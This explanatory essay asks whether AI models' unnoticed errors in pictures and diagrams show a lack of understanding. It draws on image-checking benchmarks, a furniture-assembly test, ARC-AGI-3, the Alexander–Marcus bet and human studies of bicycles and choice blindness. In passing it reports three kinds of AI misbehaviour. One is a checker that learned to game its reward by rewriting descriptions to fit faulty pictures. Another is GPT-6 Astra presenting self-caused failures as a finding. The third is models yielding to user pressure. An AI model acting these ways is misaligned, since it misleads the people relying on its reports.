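The checker that catches more faults gives the worse result in both columns, because it also sends more correct drawings back for revision. Both checkers help the weaker system and harm the stronger one, which has more correct drawings that revision can spoil. This may be why the fake checker, which returned the same complaint every time, helped Qwen but lowered Gemini's results.

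A similar loss occurs with image generators. In *Benchmarking and Evolving Reason-Reflect-Rectify for Reflective Visual Generation*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B check pictures made by the generator Qwen-Image and write instructions for a separate image editor. The pictures' average score on GenEval++, a test of how well pictures match detailed requests, fell from 0.654 to 0.639 after one round and 0.571 after two. The researchers attribute the drop to false alarms, in which the checker reported errors that weren't there. Sending the request and picture back to the editor without any check scored higher, at 0.668 after one round and 0.654 after two.

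Wang, Lou and colleagues reversed the result by training the checker with rewards for correct verdicts and successful repairs. The trained checker raised the score to 0.704 after one round and 0.714 after two. It also raised BAGEL's score from 0.421 to 0.532 and that of OpenAI's GPT Image from 0.793 to 0.829. The checker was a fairly small model, so some of the faults GPT Image left must not be very hard to find.

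### Image generators that inspect their drafts

The makers of the leading image generators describe a thinking stage but give few details about it. The reasoning OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Images 2.0 could mean planning the picture, inspecting it, or both.

Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* points more towards planning, describing a process in Gemini 3 Pro Image that "refines composition prior to generation". The documentation of CometAPI, which resells access to AI models, adds that thinking in Gemini 3 image models produces interim images before the final one. A model could inspect its interim images, but producing them doesn't mean it checks them, and a reseller is a weak source for how Google's models work. Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published how often its models find faults in their own drafts.

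Both companies also let users request corrections. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends revising pictures through conversation, and OpenAI lets users of Images 2.5 place comments on a picture. OpenAI also says this version is better at changing only what the user asks. That makes repairs more reliable, but the user still has to notice the fault, as Willison did.

OpenAI reports testing its content-policy monitor with requests designed to produce forbidden pictures. The monitor caught 87.3% of the 685 offending pictures made in ordinary mode and 76.9% of the 464 made in thinking mode. These figures don't include false alarms on acceptable pictures, but they show that a commercial image system can have a component that checks every finished picture and catches most faults of a particular kind. A similar monitor for wrong labels or missing parts would be possible in principle,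 though it would have to judge each picture against its own request.

*Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the research model BAGEL drew five apples when asked for four. When the researchers returned the picture and asked BAGEL to evaluate it, it counted the apples correctly. They found similar failures with spatial relations and physical plausibility. In such cases, the model can detect the error and only needs to be given the picture or told to look at it.

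Ren and colleagues built a system that uses this ability. A language model makes a rough draft of the picture as a series of tokens, compares the draft with the request and describes what is wrong. An image generator then draws the final picture from the request, the draft and the criticism. On GenEval, an easier benchmark related to GenEval++, the system scored 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the same generator alone. The counting score rose from 0.78 to 0.90.

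The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the criticism, because the new system also added a draft, a language model to interpret the request, and further training. The model also never inspects the final picture, so it can't catch faults that appear in the last stage.

### Finding a fault and fixing it

A model that finds a fault may still be unable to repair it. ChatGPT's leaking coffee cup was an early example. Wang, Lou and colleagues measured this gap with R3-Bench, a set of 670 pictures, 448 of which don't match their text requests. For each picture, a model judges whether it matches the request, explains any mismatch and writes an instruction for an image editor.

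The diagnosis score is the share of pictures the model judges correctly. For a faulty picture, its explanation must also be right. To score the repair, another model answers questions about the requested details before and after the edit. If v is the score for the details the picture gets right, the repair score is

(v after − v before) ÷ (1 − v before).

A picture that goes from half right to three quarters right therefore scores 0.5, and a negative score means the edit made the picture worse.

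| Model | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| OmniVerifier | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| BAGEL, with its own editor | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| OmniGen2, with its own editor | 0.51 | −0.19 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that models are good at diagnosing faults but often fail to repair them. Comparing the two columns doesn't establish this, because the scores measure different things. A model that approved every picture would score 0.33 for diagnosis without finding any faults, while one that changed nothing would score zero for repair.

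Comparing models within each column is more informative. OmniVerifier, a model built for checking pictures, matched Qwen3-VL-8B on diagnosis and used the same editor, but its repair score was less than a third as high. Its instructions to the editor must therefore have been much less useful.

Success at repair also depends on the kind of fault. For faults in objects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.96 for diagnosis and 0.94 for repair. For faults in the number of objects, it scored 0.95 for diagnosis but only 0.39 for repair. Image generators are poor at drawing exact numbers of objects, as the test with 13 eggs showed, so an editor may fail even with a clear instruction. Gemini's instructions probably contributed to the low score as well, since GPT-5.2 reached 0.61 on the same task with the same editor.

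Training can widen the gap between diagnosing an error and repairing it. When Wang, Lou and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B only for correct verdicts, its diagnosis score rose from 0.72 to 0.81, but its repair score fell from 0.38 to 0.29. The model had learned to rewrite the description to fit the faulty picture instead of producing an instruction to change it. When the reward also depended on the edited picture, the scores rose to 0.84 for diagnosis and 0.47 for repair.

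An experiment with charts found an even larger difference within a single model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained BAGEL to draw charts, inspect them and write programs for them. The programs supplied training examples, both correct charts and charts with known errors. After three rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 17.0% to 84.1% at verifying charts, but only from 26.6% to 31.7% at drawing them. Ordinary further training brought drawing accuracy to 27.3%.

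In the drawing test, an outside model answered questions about each finished chart. For questions about the value of a particular bar or point, the answer matched the request only 3.0% of the time, and three rounds of training didn't change this. The outside model could read 96.5% of such values in correct charts, so most of the errors were in the drawings. The model that drew the charts still seems to have had some idea how a bar's height relates to its value, judging by its results as an inspector, though these charts alone don't show it.

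Wang, Shi and colleagues used the inspector only to plan the training. In normal use, the model draws each chart in one go without inspecting it. Their results therefore show only that learning to recognise a good chart does little by itself to improve the drawing, not how good the charts would be if the model redrew the ones the inspector rejected.

### A painting and paid work

Thijs Simonian of OpenAI's robotics team connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm, supplied paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Williams calls the results after five iterations "astonishingly good".

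A model can't work out from its commands alone how a cheap arm will spread paint, so the improvement probably depended on information about the earlier attempts, which could have come from Astra's own inspection of the canvas or from Simonian. Five attempts without a view of the canvas would be a useful comparison. Astra also had a reference picture to copy, which makes faults easier to find. Someone checking an invented bicycle has no such picture and has to know how the parts should work. This was also only one demonstration, by an employee of the company that makes the model.

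Commercial projects are a more demanding test, because the agent has to decide for itself when its work is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These success rates don't measure how many of the failed projects had visible faults that the agent should have caught, because an incomplete set of files and a drawing with a part in the wrong place would both count as failures.

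### What remains when the model can look

Not seeing the picture best explains faults that the model can't predict from its code or plan, such as text that overflows its box. A capable model can often find and correct these once it sees the picture. Seeing the picture only partly solves the problem of BAGEL's fifth apple, because the model can count the apples but may not be able to draw just four.

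Gemini missed many small faults in its nearly correct TikZ diagrams even when it received the pictures and had instructions to check them. Not seeing the drawings can't explain those misses, and failing to use an existing ability explains them poorly because the researchers had explicitly asked for a check. Poor perception is more likely, perhaps combined with a tendency to approve. To correct a mislabelled bicycle, the model would therefore need to receive the picture, see where each label line ends, and move the misplaced line without disturbing the rest of the drawing.

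## Wrongly assembled furniture and what rising scores show

The leading AI model of November 2025 found the mistake in 28% of a set of photographs of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could find it in about 80%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). Some people infer from rises like this that models' visual errors are temporary.

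The figures come from Epoch AI's Furniture Assembly Benchmark. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, an automatically written news item, describes the test's basic design. The model is given 60 photographs of furniture that people deliberately misassembled, and it has to compare each one with the assembly manual and identify the mistake, such as a bracket facing the wrong way.

Epoch's staff had tried other versions first. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes one in which they laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of furniture and asked AI systems at which step of the manual each part first appears. In another, they acted as the AI's robot and followed its building instructions almost exactly. Ethnos' *AI vs IKEA* (2026) reports that Epoch's Greg Burnham called the results often chaotic and preferred a colleague's idea of asking the model to find mistakes.

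With 60 photographs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the rise from 28% is far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have trained on the test's photographs, because OpenAI released the model about three weeks before Epoch published the results. OpenAI may still have trained it on similar tasks.

Neither DoNews nor gen-ai.news gives a score for people or describes the photographs that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, so we can't tell how 80% compares with a careful person holding the manual, or whether the remaining errors involve tiny details or obvious ones. Another spatial test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, does have a human baseline. AI agents turn about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments into floor plans, which are scored on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score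 0.586. That is well short of perfect, so the model and the people could still be making quite different mistakes.

### Finding mistakes on request

The furniture test is evidence against the explanation that models lack understanding, at least for GPT-6 Astra. Its training data probably includes many pictures of finished IKEA shelves but few of half-built ones with a deliberate fault. A model that relied only on how furniture usually looks would tend to overlook the fault, as the 2025 models overlooked a dog's fifth leg.

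The manual makes the task easier, though, because a model could notice that a bracket faces left in the photograph and right in the manual without knowing what the bracket holds up. To test whether a model knows what the parts do, Epoch could remove the manual and ask which pieces of furniture would collapse.

The model is also told to look for a mistake, and every photograph contains one. It has to identify the right fault, so it can't score well by objecting to everything, but the test doesn't measure how often it would object to correctly assembled furniture. The test also doesn't show whether the model would mention the fault if someone asked only what colour the shelf was.

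Most importantly for the question of unnoticed errors, other people made these mistakes. A model can be good at finding faults when asked and still not look for them in what it has just made. In Epoch's tests on its own research work, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, set an output limit too low and then presented the resulting failures as a finding.

### A three-year bet on composed scenes

A bet from 2022 shows how hard it is to agree on what a solved test means. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, could not reliably combine objects as requested. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a slightly better language model to solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that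 solving them properly would be about as hard as building general AI.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms they agreed. On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would draw ten pictures for each of five scenes:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting, set in a factory, in which a man looks at a cat in a top hat
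- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

A scene passed if at least one of its ten pictures was correct in every detail. Alexander would win $100 if three scenes passed, and the writer Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed. The pictures could show robots instead of people because some generators refused to draw people.

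Alexander claimed victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its graders examine the pictures, of which they accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

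| Pictures from | Scenes passed |
|---|---|
| June 2022, best model available | 0 |
| September 2022, Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024, DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024, Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025, ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

Even the later results were open to dispute. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited Imagen 3 with four scenes. In 2025 Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Five scenes had passed and only three were needed, so the ball's colour did not affect the outcome.

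The terms of the bet were lenient. A generator that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct picture of a given scene in ten attempts. It therefore has about a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five scenes and winning the bet.

Alexander reports that GPT-4o did much better, getting all five scenes right on the first try. A generator with a one-in-ten success rate would do that about once in 100,000 sets of five. But a generator that was right 55% of the time would do it about one time in 20, so a sample of five is too small to establish that GPT-4o drew scenes of this kind reliably.

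In his own follow-up, Alexander gave GPT-4o a request it didn't get quite right: a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admits the model has access to the request the whole time. He expects the problem to go away when a system can draw part of a picture, check it against the request and continue.

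In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specific terms of the bet and that the field has made some progress. But he objects that Alexander went from five prompts to the claim that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or build wholes in terms of their parts. Marcus calls this a motte and bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then acts as if they had proved a much bolder one.

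That criticism is fair given how Alexander described the bet, since he had said that AI would "master image compositionality". An AI that had mastered it should be able to combine new parts and handle longer combinations, as the harder fox picture required. However, Vitor had cited the five original failures as evidence that AI lacked a world model. If they were, the five successes must be at least some evidence against that.

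### Replacing a solved test

Alexander argues more generally in Astral Codex Ten that whenever people have claimed AI could never do something without real understanding, AI has done it with better pattern-matching. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, couldn't add 2 and 1, and Marcus took such failures as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. In Alexander's view, models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and "real understanding" is our name for patterns as deep as the ones people can match.

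On this view, DALL-E 2 could have lacked understanding in 2022. Alexander disagrees with Marcus mainly about whether understanding required a different kind of system. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus, says his main claim in 2022 was about purely scaling training data. If so, a later system that could draw the scenes wouldn't refute him if something other than more data made the difference. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o to settle whether something else did.

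Sceptics often replace a solved test with a harder one, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. But sceptics can do this honestly. If anyone who understands a scene can draw it, then failing to draw it shows a lack of understanding, but a system might succeed without understanding the scene. It might have trained on the test, for instance, since the five scenes of the bet were public for three years.

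But a sceptic can't treat failures as evidence and successes as worthless. If U means that the model understands, then

P(U) = P(U given a pass) × P(pass) + P(U given a fail) × P(fail).

The probability we assign before the test to the model understanding is the average of the probabilities we would assign after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower the probability, a pass must raise it.

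A failure can change the probability that a model understands much more than a pass does. Suppose that probability is 50% before the test, and that a model that understands passes 95% of the time, while one that doesn't passes 60% of the time because its makers trained it on similar tests. A failure then lowers the probability of understanding to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%. If training lets a model without understanding pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to just 51%.

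These invented figures support the sceptic only if models that understand almost always pass, and many of the cases so far give reason to doubt that. A model may know what a brake does but misplace the label line, or never receive the image it drew. If models that understand fail 35% of the time for such reasons, and models that don't understand fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a model understands only from 50% to 47%.

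Both sides also choose their examples. Critics publish the tests that models fail and lose interest in those they pass, so new failures would keep appearing even if models were improving quickly at everything. Optimists list the tests that models have passed. Benchmark design adds another bias. Hong and colleagues point out that designers often choose tasks to measure progress over earlier AI systems rather than to compare AI with people. Designers look for tasks that current models do badly but not hopelessly, and scores on those tasks are the most likely to rise soon.

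Fixing the tests in advance removes some of this freedom. Marcus did so at the end of 2024, when he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks. But a test with clear terms can still be a poor measure of what people want to know. Alexander's bet was also fixed in advance, yet after grading the 2024 pictures, Edwin Chen wrote *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, in which he questioned how well the bet measured image understanding.

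### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games

A test on unfamiliar material is harder to pass from memory. ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation ARC Prize, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

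| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the harness makes a large difference at every setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9% in its summary of results. ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

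The Provider Adapter harness lets GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning from earlier moves, and in that respect it is closer to how people normally play. With that reasoning, the model could solve nearly all of the material, though its 62.7% score without it might have suggested that it did not understand a third. At least in these games, most of the shortfall came from the model not having its earlier reasoning available while playing.

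ARC Prize also counted moves. It had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, so it wasn't solving the games by trying everything.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game, recording the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. One note gives the turn number, then the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. In a separate trial that let the model run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with moving guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. That program gave the model a way to notice its own errors. Unlike most drawings, however, the games have fixed rules that make predictions easy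 to check.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, an approach he has advocated for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust this ability is, and that nobody yet knew. He also suspected that GPT-6 Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and would do best where answers can be verified. He called these views very tentative, partly because OpenAI had said little about how the system works.

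Marcus had argued from faulty pictures that the systems of the time lacked a global comprehension of the world. He now concedes that at least one system can, to some extent, build internal models of how things work, which is one of the common meanings of understanding. His question about robustness is about how far that ability extends.

It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra shows that Marcus was right about how to build AI. ARC Prize describes the shorthand as something the model produced while playing, not as a component that engineers added. If the ability came from ordinary training, Marcus was right that symbolic models are useful, but his opponents were right that such training could produce them. If OpenAI built in special machinery for symbols, Marcus has a stronger claim to have also been right about how to build AI.

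ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence, since the test games are far simpler than the real world. The results also don't show how well the model reads photographs, but they weaken the general claim that models succeed only on familiar material.

### What a trend can establish

A rising score can disprove the claim that no system of a certain kind will ever do something, but it can't show by itself why earlier systems failed. A child who can't add fractions at seven but can at ten didn't understand them at seven, even though the failure was temporary. The model that found 28% of the furniture mistakes may have lacked understanding that GPT-6 Astra has, or it may have understood the manuals but seen the photographs poorly.

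Researchers would need to know what changed between the models to choose between these explanations. The new model may have a better image encoder, more training in comparing pictures, or tools for enlarging parts of a photograph. Epoch could test the older model again with close-up photographs or an accurate written description of how the parts fit together. If its score rose to near 80%, poor perception would explain most of the difference. If it still missed the mistakes, that would support the no-understanding explanation.

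The same approach can make the wider dispute easier to settle. These observations would count against one side or the other:

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| New models pass a published test but fail on close variants, such as furniture from a small workshop | The claim that the underlying weakness has gone |
| New models pass unfamiliar private tests at the first attempt | The claim that they succeed only by training for the test |
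| A simple failure survives several generations of models while other scores rise | The claim that all such failures are temporary |
| Models find faults in their own pictures as often as in other people's, without a request to look | The claim that they can detect faults only when someone points them towards one |

There is already some evidence for the second and third rows. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit the second, although OpenAI could have trained it on similar games. Exact counting fits the third fairly well, since several image systems still couldn't draw 13 eggs in November 2026. But in 2025 ChatGPT could handle most of the requests about the function of parts that it had failed in 2024. Past progress is therefore good evidence that many visual errors will disappear, but it doesn't help much in predicting which ones or when.

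Extrapolating the furniture scores wouldn't help much. If they kept rising at their average rate over the ten months to September 2026, they would pass 100% in January 2027. They must level off, and the test could still be useful then if Epoch published the photographs that the best models continued to get wrong. If the mistakes in those photographs involved tiny screws and hidden brackets, that would suggest a limit of visual perception. It would be much harder to explain that way if the models were still missing a shelf without supports.

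## People who cannot draw a bicycle

The argument from unnoticed errors assumes that anyone who understands a subject will notice an obvious mistake in it. *The science of cycology* (2006), by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, offers good evidence of how people do with bicycles. Lawson gave people a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing and asked them to add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain. She then asked them to pick the correct version of each from four pictures, to check whether their mistakes came only from poor drawing.

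Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle. A frame that joins the front wheel to the back one makes steering impossible, and pedals in the wrong place can't drive the chain. Most people who got the chain wrong looped it around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

| Group | Frame wrong | Pedals wrong | Chain wrong | Any error in the drawing | Any error in choosing pictures |
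|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 people, mostly non-cyclists | 12% | 7% | 36% | 44% | 40% |
| 94 similar people, told to think about how a bicycle works | 23% | 11% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 68 experienced cyclists | 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-cyclists with a real bicycle in view | 2% | 3% | 12% | 16% | 12% |

The figures for separate parts in the last row come from an earlier web article by Lawson, also called *The Science of Cycology*.

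Lawson told the second group that wobbly lines didn't matter, and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. This advice didn't lower the error rate for either sex. The second group made more errors overall than the first, mostly because it included more women, who made about three times as many errors as men for reasons Lawson could not establish. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the errors, since 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride.

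In people, a bad drawing of a bicycle is fairly good evidence of a poor grasp of how bicycles work, though not evidence that the person understands nothing about them. Lawson concluded that most people's understanding of bicycles is sketchy and shallow, and the cyclists, who presumably understood bicycles better, made few errors. If a drawing were equally likely to come from the first group or the cyclists, an error would raise the probability that a non-cyclist drew it to 83%. This weakens the obvious reply to Marcus's complaint about ChatGPT's bicycle, which is that a mislabelled brake proves little if many people can't place a chain.

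Lawson describes an accident that is a better example of understanding without noticing. An experienced scuba diver, she went to fetch lead weight belts from a boat for herself and two friends. She slipped into the water with all three and sank. She knew that the belts were heavy and that her own left her only just buoyant, which was enough to explain the accident afterwards, but she hadn't used that knowledge beforehand. One anecdote can't show how common such lapses are, but this one closely fits the unused-ability explanation.

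### Overrating one's own understanding

People often don't realise that they lack an explanation until they have to give one. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep explanations. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They rated themselves again after answering a question about each mechanism and reading an expert's explanation.

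People rated their understanding of how mechanisms work lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully account for the effect. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know whatever they can easily look up. Some of Lawson's participants who had a real bicycle to copy decided they knew more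 about bicycles than they had thought.

Drawing a bicycle did much less to correct people's opinion of their own knowledge. The first group's average rating was 4.6 out of 7 beforehand and 4.5 afterwards, even though 44% had drawn a bicycle with a serious fault. But Lawson hadn't told them which drawings were wrong, and a few seem to have noticed a fault on their own. One commented, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning".

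Language models often show the reverse pattern. Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle but not show how it works, while the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested sometimes defined a concept and then failed to produce an example of it. ChatGPT likewise explained why a cup with holes would leak and then drew a cup that would leak. Asking people for an explanation is therefore a good way to expose gaps in their understanding, but a model can give a correct explanation and still fail to apply it.

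### Defending a choice they did not make

People also miss errors that they could notice without any knowledge of mechanisms. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

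After excluding two people who noticed the trick because it was performed clumsily, the researchers had 354 switches to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) immediately. The total was at most 26% when the researchers counted every sign of detection, including photographs that people picked out after learning about the trick. People missed switches between very different faces about as often as switches between similar ones.

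People explained choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. Of those who noticed none of the switches, 84% believed they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

But people who don't object to a switch may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a computer with colour photographs, switching eight choices for each of 41 people. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs had been switched, participants identified 83% of the switches they had let pass, with few false alarms. Many had assumed they had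 pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even when they didn't object.

Identifying a switch afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, because people who know about the trick can work out which choices they wouldn't have made. The result was also much weaker for black-and-white faces, the kind of picture in the original study. The 23 people in a second experiment identified only 29% of the switches they had let pass. The 13% from 2005 therefore probably underestimates how many switches people notice, but some of the failures to notice are probably real.

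VisualSwap, in which researchers change the picture partway through a model's answer, is the closest test for models. When Shi and colleagues substituted an unrelated picture, the largest thinking model mentioned the change about a third of the time if the instruction to check came from its own output, but nearly always if it came from a user. The ordinary version of that model mentioned the change 70.4% of the time without a user's request. Johansson and colleagues similarly expected that most of their participants would have spotted the switches if asked to look for them, but didn't test this.

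The models had an easier task than the people, so the percentages that seem to put them ahead are not a fair comparison. A picture of something completely different is easier to notice than another woman's face. The models also didn't need to remember the first picture, because their written reasoning about it was still in their input. The people had to rely only on their memory of a face they had seen for a few seconds.

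Another difference is that some people invented reasons to fit the photograph in their hand, while the models often ignored the new picture and kept to what they had written. Each picture in VisualSwap also had a correct answer, and the largest thinking model usually got it wrong after the swap. The people were only stating a preference between two faces, and someone who is nearly indifferent may reasonably accept either.

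The models could have noticed the change without mentioning it, as many people did. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) offers a way to separate noticing from mentioning. It secretly replaces a word throughout a model's own reply, then scores whether the model remarks on the odd word and whether it still answers the question correctly. In VisualSwap, a model that noticed the change and used the new picture would have answered correctly even if it didn't mention the change. The wrong answers therefore show that the models failed to act on the change, whether or not they registered it internally.

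In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people and language models on text-based versions of choice blindness. Fifty people chose the better response from pairs of AI responses. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice, and they missed 91% of these switches. Wu also told 15 language models, without pressing them, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%.

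The models' original answers remained in the conversation, so they again had a written record. When that record contained the choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still almost never did. Even with a good record, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time when a user correctly stated the model's choice but pushed it to change its answer. Many people in choice-blindness experiments may also go along with the experimenter to avoid a confrontation, so silence or agreement is a poor measure of noticing in both people and models.

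### Blind patients who describe what they see

In Anton's syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, people who have lost their sight deny that they are blind, and many describe their surroundings as if they could see them. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, report the case of an 83-year-old woman whose strokes had damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. She walked into objects but denied any loss of sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings. The eyes may still work, and *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* notes that the pupils can still respond to light.

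Doctors don't know why these patients deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* favours the theory that damage to the brain's wiring disconnects areas that normally work together. The case of a 57-year-old man in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* suggests that blindness alone doesn't cause the denial. Strokes had once left him able to perceive only light, and he didn't deny his loss of sight. He developed the syndrome after another stroke five years later.

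These patients closely resemble the models in *Mirage*, which described pictures that nobody had sent. Both produce fluent descriptions without visual input, drawing on what they know about the world. A patient who describes an imaginary room presumably still knows what rooms and chairs are, so a person can fail to notice that they can't see and still understand the things they claim to see.

We can't compare detection rates, though, because doctors diagnose the syndrome only in patients who are unaware of their blindness. The syndrome also results from an injury, and a healthy person in a dark room knows that nothing is visible, whereas the models that produced mirages were working normally. The models' failure was also easier to correct, since OpenAI reported far fewer confident answers about missing charts from GPT-5 than from the earlier o3. Anton's syndrome shows that a person can know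 about the world without knowing whether they can see, but it doesn't show that models fail for a similar reason.

### What people can do that models may not

Someone who draws a bicycle badly usually has abilities that make the bad drawing seem less serious. Three of them matter here.

People can usually correct their idea of a bicycle by looking at one. With a real bicycle in view, 84% of Lawson's non-cyclists drew it without a serious error. They were copying, so the experiment didn't test whether they would find a fault in a finished drawing. But someone who can copy the chain correctly can probably also notice a misplaced one. The strongest models now share much of this ability. GPT-6 Astra found about 80% of the mistakes in photographs of furniture by comparing them with the manual. In 2025, leading models still seldom noticed that two animals shown side by side had different numbers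 of legs.

People can also learn from very little instruction. Lawson didn't retest her participants after showing them the right answer, but she cites research in which 15 seconds of deliberate study greatly improved people's memory of a coin's features, and the benefits were still large a week later. Models can do this only in part. Conversations don't change a model's parameters, so a correction normally affects the model only while it remains in the conversation or in saved notes. Within a session, GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but Doubao kept drawing the wrong number of eggs after users corrected it.

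Nearly all of Lawson's participants could ride a bicycle, which is evidence, independent of their drawings, that they understood something about bicycles. Lawson points out that a rider needs to know that pushing the pedal moves the bicycle forward, but not how the chain makes that happen. Chatbots and image generators can't ride, so the equivalent evidence has to come from other tasks, such as explaining what a brake does or finding a fault in someone else's bicycle.

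### Which errors count against understanding

The human cases show that someone can understand a subject, be able to see a mistake in it, and still not notice the mistake. Lawson understood weight belts, and the people in the choice-blindness experiments could tell the faces apart. A model that misses its own error may therefore still understand the subject, but missing the error isn't evidence that it does, because a system with no understanding would miss errors too.

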